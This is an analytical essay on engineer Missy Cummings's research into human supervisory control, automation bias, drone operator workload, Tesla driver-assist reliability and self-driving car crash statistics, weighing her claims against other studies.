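# Missy Cummings on human supervisory control, automation bias and the limits of autonomy

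## Supervisory control and automation bias

Mary "Missy" Cummings is an American engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, at first military aircraft and missiles and more recently cars. She was a US Navy officer and pilot from 1988 to 1999 and one of the Navy's first female fighter pilots, according to George Mason University, where she now directs the Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center. Her 2004 doctorate from the University of Virginia dealt with decision-support software that helps military commanders choose among options. She then taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and at Duke University, where she ran the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory, before moving to George Mason. She has also served as senior safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator.

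Cummings became interested in supervisory control through flying jets. She first flew the A-4, an analogue jet in which the pilot directly controlled the surfaces that steer the plane. She then flew the F-18, in which a computer reads the position of the stick and works out how to move those surfaces. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) she recalls that during her three years on the F-18 one person a month died on average, and she blames all of those deaths on failures between human and machine. This is a sweeping claim made from memory, but airliners were also crashing in those years because pilots were unsure whether they or the autopilot had control. She went back to university to work on that problem.

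### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed, while the system does the moment-to-moment work. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the supervisor's job as a cycle of planning a task, instructing the computer, watching for errors, stepping in when necessary and learning from the result. Because the work is mostly mental and comes in bursts, one person can supervise several processes at once. An air traffic controller can likewise handle many aircraft because the pilots do the flying.

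In 1978 Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who co-wrote that report, and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of how much a system does by itself. Cummings uses it throughout her early work. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 upward it acts first and tells the person less and less, until at level 10 it ignores the person.

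In work for the Navy, Cummings studied how operators decide which Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile to redirect in flight. An enemy air-defence launcher might switch on its radar during a strike, for example, and one of the missiles already in the air would have to attack it. At level 2 the computer lists every missile that could reach the launcher, and the operator compares them and picks one. At level 6 the computer picks a missile and diverts it unless the operator objects within, say, thirty seconds. At level 10 it diverts a missile without consulting anyone. The same missile may be chosen in all three cases, but the operator has to understand less at the higher levels. At level 2 the operator has to think about the problem before any missile is diverted, while at level 6 the operator can let the time run out without having understood it.

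Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan use the Patriot air-defence missile's level 6 mode as a warning in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. In this automatic mode, where crews usually left the system, operators had about 15 seconds to reject a launch. In March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The radar could show false targets when batteries stood close together, and 15 seconds was too short to identify these or check by another channel whether an aircraft was friendly, so operators had very little basis for a veto.

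### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or the absence of an alarm, without checking other available information. It can cause omission errors, in which a person misses an event because the machine raised no alarm. It can also cause commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice that other available information contradicts, whether or not they looked at that information.

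Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, usually refers to slack monitoring of an automated process that nearly always works, often because other tasks compete for attention. Both differ from justified trust. If an aid is right 99 times in 100 and checking it is slow, it is sensible to follow it without checking, even on the occasion when it fails. An accident alone therefore cannot establish automation bias. The evidence has to come from situations in which better information was easily available, and ideally in which people without the aid did better.

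For a test reported in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain trained 64 University of Virginia undergraduates for about an hour and a half and gave each two Tomahawk retargeting problems on paper. The students saw a grid showing which missiles could reach a new target and how long remained to decide, and circled the missile they would divert. They had only the grid in one trial, while the other added circles shaded from white to black to show how the computer ranked three candidate missiles. For half the students, the computer's top choice was wrong because the briefing included intelligence that the computer's algorithm could not take into account.

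Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, and they were just as fast when it was wrong. Their accuracy did not improve significantly overall (p = .222; the usual threshold is .05). In trials with a ranking, wrong answers were more common when the ranking was wrong (p = .024). Cummings and Guerlain took this as a sign of automation bias but conceded that the test does not establish cause. Students given a wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, so some of their errors may have come from the harder problem. The paper does not report a comparison with students solving that same problem unaided, which would separate the two explanations.

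Cummings included the result in her 2004 paper *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, where she numbered the two displays as levels 3 and 4 instead of 1 and 2. She argues more broadly that time pressure worsens automation bias, because people in a hurry are less likely to look for evidence against an answer the computer has already given.

A later experiment from her MIT laboratory fits half of that argument. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match Tomahawk missiles to missions, by hand or with an automatic matching tool. In one condition, new orders reversed the missions' priorities with 90 seconds left. Among the 16 participants whose data they analysed, time pressure doubled the odds of using the tool (with a wide margin of uncertainty, from 1.16 to 3.42 times),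 but performance did not suffer. Some participants refused to use the tool because the instructions had described its solutions as less than optimal, and the experimenters had the impression that these participants coped worst with the new orders. The participant who scored best under time pressure trusted the tool, accepted its plan and then changed a pair of missiles. Relying more on a machine when time is short can therefore be the right response, at least when the machine's answers always satisfy the hard constraints, as they did here.

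### Testing the idea against other research

The psychologist Linda Skitka made the comparison missing from the Tomahawk study. For *Automation*, a report to NASA, she had 80 undergraduates work through a simplified flight simulation in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button at points along a route. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. This group were told that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

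Of the six events that the aid failed to flag, people with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while people without it missed 0.18. Of the six wrong instructions, people with the aid obeyed 3.92 on average, although a reliable gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81 percent of events when it caught 94 percent. People can evidently underestimate a machine and still rely on it instead of checking for themselves, which suggests that simply warning operators about its failures will not help much.

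The same people did better overall with the aid, getting 88.67 events right against 83.68 without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and lost about six on the other twelve. But the group without the aid does less harm overall if a mistake on one of those twelve events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary miss. That is easy to imagine with a missile or an airliner, but not with a spelling checker.

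Skitka concluded that omission errors come from having the aid and not from a general lack of vigilance. The data support that conclusion, but they do not separate automation bias from complacency caused by automation, because both would make people with an aid miss more. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both in the journal *Human Factors* in 2010 and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to each. They also found the two in both experts and novices, and held that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias.

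*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) challenges that last conclusion. In the study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. After a first answer, they usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could then change their minds. The advice was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

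In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. Those percentages include the rounds in which the advice was right. For the rounds in which it was wrong, the rates estimated by the study's statistical model were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when testing was still going on, while the difference had little effect on the young civilians.

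This suggests that military education protects against automation bias, but there are other explanations. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. Civilians identified 52 percent, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The surveys were also three years apart, with the public gaining experience of chatbots in between, and people were not randomly assigned to West Point. Cadets changed their answers about as often after a human's advice (6.1 percent) as after a machine's (6.5 percent), so they seem to resist bad advice in general. Because every change of answer followed advice, the experiment could detect only commission errors, not the omission errors that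 matter most to someone watching a system that seldom fails.

Kahn and colleagues also measured the opposite error, unwarranted distrust, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Their example is the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew overrode it. In the experiment, cadets were warier of bad AI advice than civilians were, but they rejected correct advice about as often, in 44.4 percent of rounds compared with 45.1 percent for civilians.

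The size of those last figures is somewhat suspect. The study counts a person as following advice only if the person switches answers. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the cadet had no reason to switch. If so, 44 percent overstates the distrust, possibly by a lot. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure does not distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

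### How much to automate

Cummings favours high automation for rigid tasks that need no flexibility, on systems that rarely fail, and less automation where conditions change quickly and the computer cannot know everything relevant. The Tomahawk decision contains both kinds of task. Finding the missiles that have enough fuel and the right warhead requires only applying rules, but with up to 128 missiles in a strike, it would overwhelm a person. Choosing the best of them may depend on facts that an algorithm may be unable to take into account, such as a missile's failing communications or a report that another target will probably appear soon. Cummings and Guerlain therefore set the next prototype to level 7 for the search and level 1 for the choice. They planned to reconsider having the computer make recommendations once tests of the prototype had shown how people made the decision.

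They could also point to a study of pilots dealing with ice on their wings. Accurate computer advice helped the pilots, but with wrong advice they did worse than pilots who had no aid. The study recommended displaying the state of the aircraft rather than what the pilot should do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

Too little automation also causes problems, which Cummings and colleagues say include overload in routine work, inconsistent decisions and boredom. Choosing a level of automation means balancing different kinds of failure, and her experiments with drones show how awkward that can be.

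### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Armed forces would like one operator to run many drones, and companies with self-driving cars face a similar question about the staff who give remote assistance. The usual starting point is an estimate called fan-out, which comes from research on ground robots:

FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore that performance. If a drone can fly alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the operator can look after five others while it flies, so the estimate is 10/2 + 1 = 6 drones per operator.

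An operator who spends two minutes on each of six drones in a twelve-minute cycle is busy the whole time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite research in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. That limit alone would reduce the number of drones this operator can handle from six to four.

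Their main objection is that the formula leaves out waiting. A drone in trouble may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one. It may also wait because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong, which they call a loss of situation awareness (knowing what is going on, what it means and what will happen next). Both delays lengthen the time the drone spends in trouble, so Cummings and Mitchell add them to the bottom of the fraction:

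FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

IT already includes the time a drone waits while the operator thinks through its problem. If each drone in the example also waits half a minute in a queue and two and a half minutes for the operator to notice it, WT is three minutes and the estimate falls to 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3, half the original figure.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Plans changed 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. Each participant used one of four displays: a table of times, a graphic timeline, a timeline that also predicted busy periods and recommended changes, or a timeline with a computer that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Delays from unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35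 seconds for delays from queueing. In the busier session, accounting for the delays reduced the predicted number of vehicles one operator could control by 36 percent with the most automated display and by up to 67 percent with the others.

The display with recommendations was meant to lighten the work, but operators performed worst with it. They became absorbed in smoothing out the busy periods that the computer predicted and lost track of what the drones were doing. The display that fired by itself did best on several measures, but its users also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake, as Mitchell and colleagues report in their fuller account of the experiment. Operators got more done with this highest level of automation than with the lower ones in a mission full of changes, which counts against Cummings's rule about automation, but the rule is meant to prevent the kind of errors they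 made. With three people per display, neither result is firm, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. They also offer their formula as an upper limit for identical, independent vehicles, not as a forecast of how many a person will actually manage.

The limit depends on the type of vehicle. In an earlier simulation by Cummings and Guerlain, Navy personnel could manage 12 Tomahawk missiles, but their performance dropped at 16. An operator can manage more missiles than drones because missiles need no help with flying or landing and perform fewer kinds of tasks. Better automation can raise the limit by lengthening the time a vehicle can be left alone and shortening the time it needs attention. The time an operator takes to notice trouble is harder to eliminate. In the worked example, cutting the two minutes of attention to zero raises the estimate only from three drones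 to about four, because the three minutes of waiting remain.

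## Driver assistance and self-driving cars

Driver assistance systems such as Tesla Autopilot steer, brake and accelerate while the human driver remains responsible. Cummings argues that drivers trust these systems too much and take more risks as a result. A self-driving car has no one at the wheel, so its safety does not depend on a driver's attention. Cummings argues that its AI fails in ways its developers did not foresee and still relies on people outside the car.

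### Driver assistance

A driver using Autopilot supervises a machine that seldom fails and must step in when it does. To keep the driver attentive, the car periodically prompts them to turn the steering wheel slightly. It should also hand back control when it can no longer follow the road. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) tested how reliably the car does both. In March 2020, they randomly picked three 2018 Model 3 cars from a car-sharing service in North Carolina. One person drove all three and pretended to be distracted.

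On a highway at 70 mph, the driver of each of three Teslas kept both hands off the wheel until the car gave an alert to put them back. Tesla's documentation implied an alert about every 25 seconds, but the alerts came after about 32. Two of the cars otherwise drove well. The third swung from side to side in its lane and hit the rumble strips, and seven of its 23 stretches of hands-free driving ended in unsafe behaviour.

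The other tests took place on a closed track, with ten runs per car in each:

- **Roadworks.** A painted line moved the lane sideways, away from a row of cones. Two cars avoided the cones every time, while the erratic car failed to steer away in all ten runs. In 47 percent of runs the driver got no alert.
- **Drifting out of the lane.** With only cruise control on, the driver nudged the car towards the edge of the road. Emergency steering should have corrected it every time, but did so in only 21 percent of runs. In half of the runs the car neither steered nor sounded an alarm.
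- **Sharp bends without lane markings.** All three cars kept control and stopped safely in all 30 runs. In 30 percent of them, however, the car drove about a quarter of a mile without markings before it alerted the driver.

Three cars are too few to show how common such faults were, and they ran different software versions. The erratic car also had a different computer chip. The tests show that a driver could not count on an alert, even in cars of the same model and year. They did not measure whether real drivers pay less attention, because the driver was acting.

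*Finding windows of opportunity* provides better evidence on that point. Researchers observed 14 people during their first month with Autopilot. The drivers learned to answer the car's reminders faster, so fewer reminders escalated into stronger warnings. But they spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more. They had evidently learned how long the car would let them ignore the road. Although the group was small, the findings support Cummings's argument about trust and suggest that reminders can work as designed and still fail to keep a driver attentive.

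In 2023 Cummings added speeding to the risks that drivers take with these systems. Crash records alone cannot establish that drivers speed more when using them. If driver assistance prevented some crashes at ordinary speeds, speeding would account for a larger share of the remaining crashes even if nobody drove faster. Showing a change in behaviour would require comparing the same drivers' speeds with the system on and off.

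US investigators are looking mainly at the system's own failures. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system despite its name, copes with fog, glare and other poor visibility. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it can press for a recall. The inquiry covers more than 3 million cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*). Newsday (2026) reported that the software had failed to alert drivers quickly when its cameras were not picking out hazards, a problem similar to what Bauchwitz and Cummings found in their track tests. In December 2025 NHTSA also wrote to Tesla about a separate investigation into how Full Self-Driving handles traffic signals, signs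 and lane markings (NHTSA, 2025).

Overtrust has also become a political issue. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Edward Markey argued that Tesla had promoted Full Self-Driving with misleading safety statistics, and that such claims may affect how drivers use it (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

### Adviser to the regulator

NHTSA appointed Cummings as its senior safety adviser in October 2021. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, accused her of bias against the company. She had sat on the board of Veoneer, which supplied driver assistance technology to carmakers and so had a commercial interest in how the agency regulated that technology. NHTSA defended the appointment, and she recused herself from matters involving Tesla. She later wrote that she had received threats to her physical safety for speaking about the dangers of AI in vehicles.

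The recusal dealt with the conflict of interest inside the agency but could not settle whether her research on Tesla was fair. The 2020 test results are based on time-stamped video and published counts, and their main weakness is the small number of cars tested. After leaving NHTSA, she described what she had learned there in a 2023 article for IEEE Spectrum, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*.

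### Five lessons from self-driving cars

Cummings's first lesson is that removing the driver moves human error into the software. She rejects the claim, common among supporters of self-driving cars, that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes. NHTSA, which published the figure, had described the driver's error as the last event in a chain, not as the cause. APM Research Lab reports that Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the US crash investigation board, called the figure "dangerous" in 2022 because it obscures the role of road design and safety rules. Cummings is right to reject the statistic, but removing the last error in a chain can still prevent a crash. Crash data are needed to determine whether software makes fewer fatal errors than drivers.

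The second lesson is that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. Her main example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes suddenly for an obstacle that is not there. The third lesson is that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement under uncertainty. In June 2022 a self-driving taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, began a left turn in front of an oncoming car. The taxi wrongly predicted that the other car would turn, and stopped in the middle of the junction, where the other car hit it.

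Fourth, AI needs maintenance because streets and vehicles change. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said the car's model had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where this one ended, and had rejected correct readings from the laser sensor.

The fifth lesson is about effects on a whole city. A car that stops whenever it cannot resolve its uncertainty may be safe for its passengers but can block an ambulance. In one case, 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their operations centre and caused a large traffic jam. Cummings wants regulators with more technical knowledge to set limits on where and how the cars operate, but she does not want a ban or even a pause.

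*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) describes a crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier, yet it sped up and did not sound its horn. It then detected the pedestrian and braked hard, but struck her, and she fell underneath. Although its accelerometers registered the impact, the car moved off towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. She spent almost a year in hospital.

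Cummings argues that the car could not imagine what might happen next, and so did not slow down in advance. She adds that it "forgot" the woman once its cameras could no longer see her, because its AI had no memory. But the dragging also has a more ordinary explanation. The car had no sensors underneath, and its developers had not programmed it to stay stopped after an impact until someone could check. Engineers could fix those problems without giving the car anything like human judgement. That kind of explanation works less well for the seven seconds before the impact, when the car had the relevant prediction but did not act on it.

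According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), the victim received a settlement of roughly $10 million, and California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had been less than truthful about the crash. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

### From rear-end crashes to phantom braking

Individual crashes show what can go wrong but not how often. Cummings therefore sorted self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into four groups:

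| Category | Share of crashes | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible false detections | 50% | The car brakes, perhaps for nothing, and another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | The car fails to cope with something another road user does |
| Missed detections | 10% | The car fails to sense something, such as a pole or gate |
| Planning mistakes | 7% | The car senses the scene correctly but chooses a bad manoeuvre |

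Cummings uses the word "possible" in her label for the largest group, but in her text she states without this caution that the cars braked because they detected an obstacle that did not exist. To support this inference, she reports that about 50 percent of self-driving car crashes are rear-end impacts of this kind, compared with about 30 percent for human drivers.

Phantom braking happens, and by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. The agency later investigated sudden braking in Zoox's self-driving cars, according to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025). But a driver can also rear-end a car that braked for a real pedestrian or was waiting at a red light. To count cases of phantom braking, investigators would need the cars' sensor recordings, which would show whether anything was in the way.

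Rear-end collisions can also make up a larger share of self-driving cars' crashes without happening more often per mile. If human drivers had 100 crashes over some distance, 30 of which involved being hit from behind, a fleet with 68 percent fewer crashes, the reduction that researchers later found for the company Waymo, would have 32 over the same distance. Even if half of those were rear-end impacts, there would be 16, far fewer than 30. The percentages come from different samples, so this example only illustrates the logic. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings wrote that self-driving cars have "roughly twice the rate" of rear-end collisions. Land Line's account of her later analysis uses the same phrase for a share of crashes, not for crashes per mile.

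There is some evidence that early automated test cars were hit from behind more often than human-driven cars. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, which Cummings cites for her 30 percent figure, counted crashes in California from 2014 to 2020. Other vehicles hit the test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human-driven cars. The human rate rose to 7.6 when he used driving in business and industrial areas. Because the test cars were more often stopped than moving when hit, Goodall thought that where and when they stopped was a more plausible cause than unusually hard braking.

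More recent data are consistent with both explanations. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and found that 52 percent of the driverless cars hit from behind were stationary at impact, compared with 65 percent of human-driven cars. Phantom braking could have contributed to the crashes in which the driverless car was still moving. It could also have stopped some of the stationary cars moments before they were hit.

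### Crashes per mile

Land Line reports that Cummings also compared crash rates from December 2021 to November 2023. She put Waymo at about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, Cruise at 3,000 and Zoox at 4,000. Human drivers had 224 non-fatal crashes over the same distance, and drivers for services such as Uber had nearly 1,400. She considered the comparison statistically weak and examined the causes of the crashes instead. She still told Land Line that Waymo was at best as safe as rideshare drivers, whom she described as four to six times more dangerous than the average driver.

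The main problem is what counts as a crash. In those years self-driving companies had to report any physical contact, while people report only some of their crashes to the police. Goodall had already faulted earlier studies for this mismatch. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues adjusted for it in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total.

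In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the opposite approach and removed minor incidents from the self-driving data. They started with federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and discarded duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases in which a person was driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Only 22 percent met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases.

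For Waymo's cars, with or without a safety driver, the share was 18 percent. Applying that share to Cummings's figure of 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles leaves about 180, fewer than her 224 for human drivers. The calculation is rough because the periods do not match exactly, but it shows that the reporting rules alone could account for the gap she found.

Waymo was the only company that published enough mileage for a comparison. Its cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues compared these with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, leaving out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

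| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

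Waymo's two crashes in Austin are too few to show much. San Francisco matters more, because Waymo's advantage over human drivers there was only half as large as in Phoenix. At each area's own human crash rate, people would have had about 192 crashes over the miles Waymo drove, three times Waymo's 64, so the mix of cities does not explain the overall result.

The study also contains a real example of the pattern in the earlier illustration. Two-vehicle crashes in which the car was hit from behind made up 20 percent of Waymo's crashes and 11 percent of human drivers' crashes. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 40 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, but that figure rests on only 13 crashes, and the margin of uncertainty runs from 65 percent fewer to 3 percent more. The data therefore count against the claim that Waymo's cars have twice as many such crashes, but do not prove that they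 have fewer. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, although this figure rests on just two crashes.

The overall result of 60 to 75 percent fewer crashes is much firmer, but it has limits. It depends on a judgement about which crashes people would report. The human figures cover whole urban areas, including places where Waymo did not operate, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human ones. Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes partly because about half of its cars in the sample had nobody inside to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it is not necessarily as safe as a careful, sober driver.

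The Waymo results also don't extend to other companies. This matters for Cummings's argument because most of her worst examples involve Cruise, which had no comparable mileage. Waymo has had failures too. Cummings notes that its cars have hit poles and gates and driven into flooded roads, and that it had to recall its software because its cars kept passing stopped school buses. A low crash rate does not make such faults acceptable, and faults that rarely cause crashes barely affect the rate.

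Waymo, which has since driven much further, now says its cars have 94 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse, based on more than 220 million driverless miles, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Axios adds that companies report their data inconsistently, so there is no common standard for judging such claims. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

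### Remote assistance

Cummings's 2026 paper raises another objection, which does not depend on crash rates. She argues that no company operates an actual self-driving car, because all of them rely on remote staff. Some interpret a scene for the car and tell it what to do, while others take control from a remote cockpit. She concludes that "all self-driving is human-assisted driving" and that any claim that AI drives better than people is false.

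Waymo defines self-driving differently. Kusano and colleagues describe its service as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely", but Teoh and colleagues point out that Waymo does use remote assistance. Both statements can be true if Waymo's staff advise the car without driving it. The disagreement is then partly about whether a car that sometimes needs advice should be called self-driving.

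The crash data measure the whole service, including the cars, their maps, their restricted routes and the staff who help them, so they cannot show how the AI would perform alone. The federal database does not distinguish between a person steering a car remotely and a person answering queries from its software. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to record the two separately.

The safety record of the whole service matters most to passengers and pedestrians, and Waymo's is good. Cummings is right that this record is not enough to show that the AI itself is safer than a human driver, but she goes too far in calling that claim false. Data that cannot isolate the AI's contribution cannot show that the AI is worse than a human driver either. Remote staff are unlikely to prevent a crash that develops in a second or two, since they would have to notice the danger, understand it and respond over a wireless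 link. They could make more difference earlier, by guiding a car around a fire scene or a blocked road, but they could also cause a crash with bad advice.

Regulators would need to know how often cars request help, how long they wait and what happens when no one answers to judge how much the remote staff contribute. They could use the same figures to work out how many cars one person can safely assist, which is the fan-out problem from Cummings's drone research. A fleet that needs little help on an ordinary day may need a great deal during a power cut or a network failure, when many cars request it at once.

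## Judgement under uncertainty and the claims made for AI

Self-driving cars need remote staff because they meet situations their software cannot resolve. Cummings sees this as a limit of neural networks in general, which are programs that learn statistical associations from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. To explain what they lack, she ranks human and machine reasoning by how much uncertainty it can handle.

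### The SRKE framework

The SRKE framework divides reasoning into four kinds, based on skill, rules, knowledge and expertise, in order of increasing uncertainty. The engineer Jens Rasmussen described the first three kinds in 1983, and Cummings later added expertise.

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Cummings uses a drone to explain the four steps. The first is the skill of balanced flight, which the autopilot maintains by constantly correcting the drone's position from sensor readings. Without balanced flight, the drone can do nothing else. The second step is following mission rules, such as staying inside a set area and taking pictures. Uncertainty is already a little higher here, because clouds may hide the ground.

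Knowledge-based reasoning is needed when no rule covers the situation. In 2023 a Russian jet flew very close to a US Air Force MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller, and the drone was lost. The MQ-9 had no rules for protecting itself, and time delays kept the remote crew from intervening. A drone capable of knowledge-based reasoning would have worked out on its own that it should change course, altitude or speed.

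Decisions with no clear answer require expertise. Cummings's example is a factory that the United States bombed in the 1991 Gulf War. A sign in English identified it as a baby milk factory, but the US said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons. Whoever chose the target had to judge, under time pressure, what the plant had made before, whether Iraq could have converted it and whether the sign was a deception. People still dispute whether the factory was a legitimate target.

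These cases show that the upper steps are hard, but not that only people can reach them. Engineers could reduce the MQ-9's problem to rule-following by writing a rule that makes a drone move away from an approaching aircraft. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), Cummings put recognising a stop sign behind leaves at the knowledge step, yet this may be routine for a network that has trained on enough such signs. A task's place in the ranking therefore depends partly on what the system has already learned. In the factory case, human experts made the decision, and because nobody agrees on the right answer, nobody can score a machine against it.

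Cummings's argument from the framework has three steps:

1. Safety-critical work, in which a failure can injure or kill, sometimes requires judgement under uncertainty.
2. Neural networks match patterns and lack such judgement.
3. People must therefore supervise them.

Few engineers would dispute the need for judgement, but Cummings's claim about neural networks is more contentious. She told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, in 2021 that a network of any depth can only recognise what resembles something it has already seen, and can never reason under uncertainty. Her conclusion would follow from the much weaker claim that networks do not reason reliably when lives are at stake.

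The conclusion also assumes that a supervisor can notice the problem and act in time. The MQ-9's crew could not, and research on automation bias gives more reason to doubt this assumption. Where supervision is too slow, the argument supports limiting the machine to places with little uncertainty. Cummings allows for such uses, for example slow shuttles in protected areas.

It is less clear what judgement adds to a good estimate of probabilities. Cummings's lecture slides *Deploying AI* quote Cruise's explanation that its taxi crashed during a left turn after weighing two risky courses and choosing the one with less potential for a serious collision. A sensible driver would make the same choice. Her point is strongest for outcomes that the software's model cannot represent, because the program cannot weigh them but a person may think of them.

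### Brittleness and maturity

Cummings argues that neural networks are brittle because they lack judgement, meaning that they cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. A vision network learns from tens of thousands of pictures which patterns of edges go with the label "tiger". If snow covers part of a lane marking, the edges no longer match what the network has learned, but a human driver can infer where the line runs. Cummings distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture from sensor data, from top-down reasoning, which fills gaps in that picture using experience and expectation. She argues that machine learning is capable only of bottom-up reasoning.

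Engineers usually respond to such failures by collecting more examples. Cummings compares this to plugging a dyke with a finger, because every new sensor or condition requires more data. She also doubts that combining networks with hand-written rules would help, since neither handles much uncertainty.

In the 2021 paper, Cummings also considers how to tell when a technology is ready. NASA's scale of technology readiness runs from basic research at level 1 to proven operation at level 9. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment. Level 7, as US government auditors describe it, requires the technology to have worked in its final form in a realistic environment. Cummings put driverless cars at level 6. Companies had shown them working in places like Arizona and California, but the cars still struggled with rain, snow, low sun and faded road markings, and their sensors kept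 changing. Each new sensor meant recalibrating and retraining the software.

Mistaking level 6 for level 7 is expensive. Auditors found that in military programmes that had done so, 60 percent of cost growth came after production started. One mature part can also hide an immature one. The Boeing 737 had flown for more than fifty years, but Cummings rated the new control software in the 737 MAX at only level 5 or 6.

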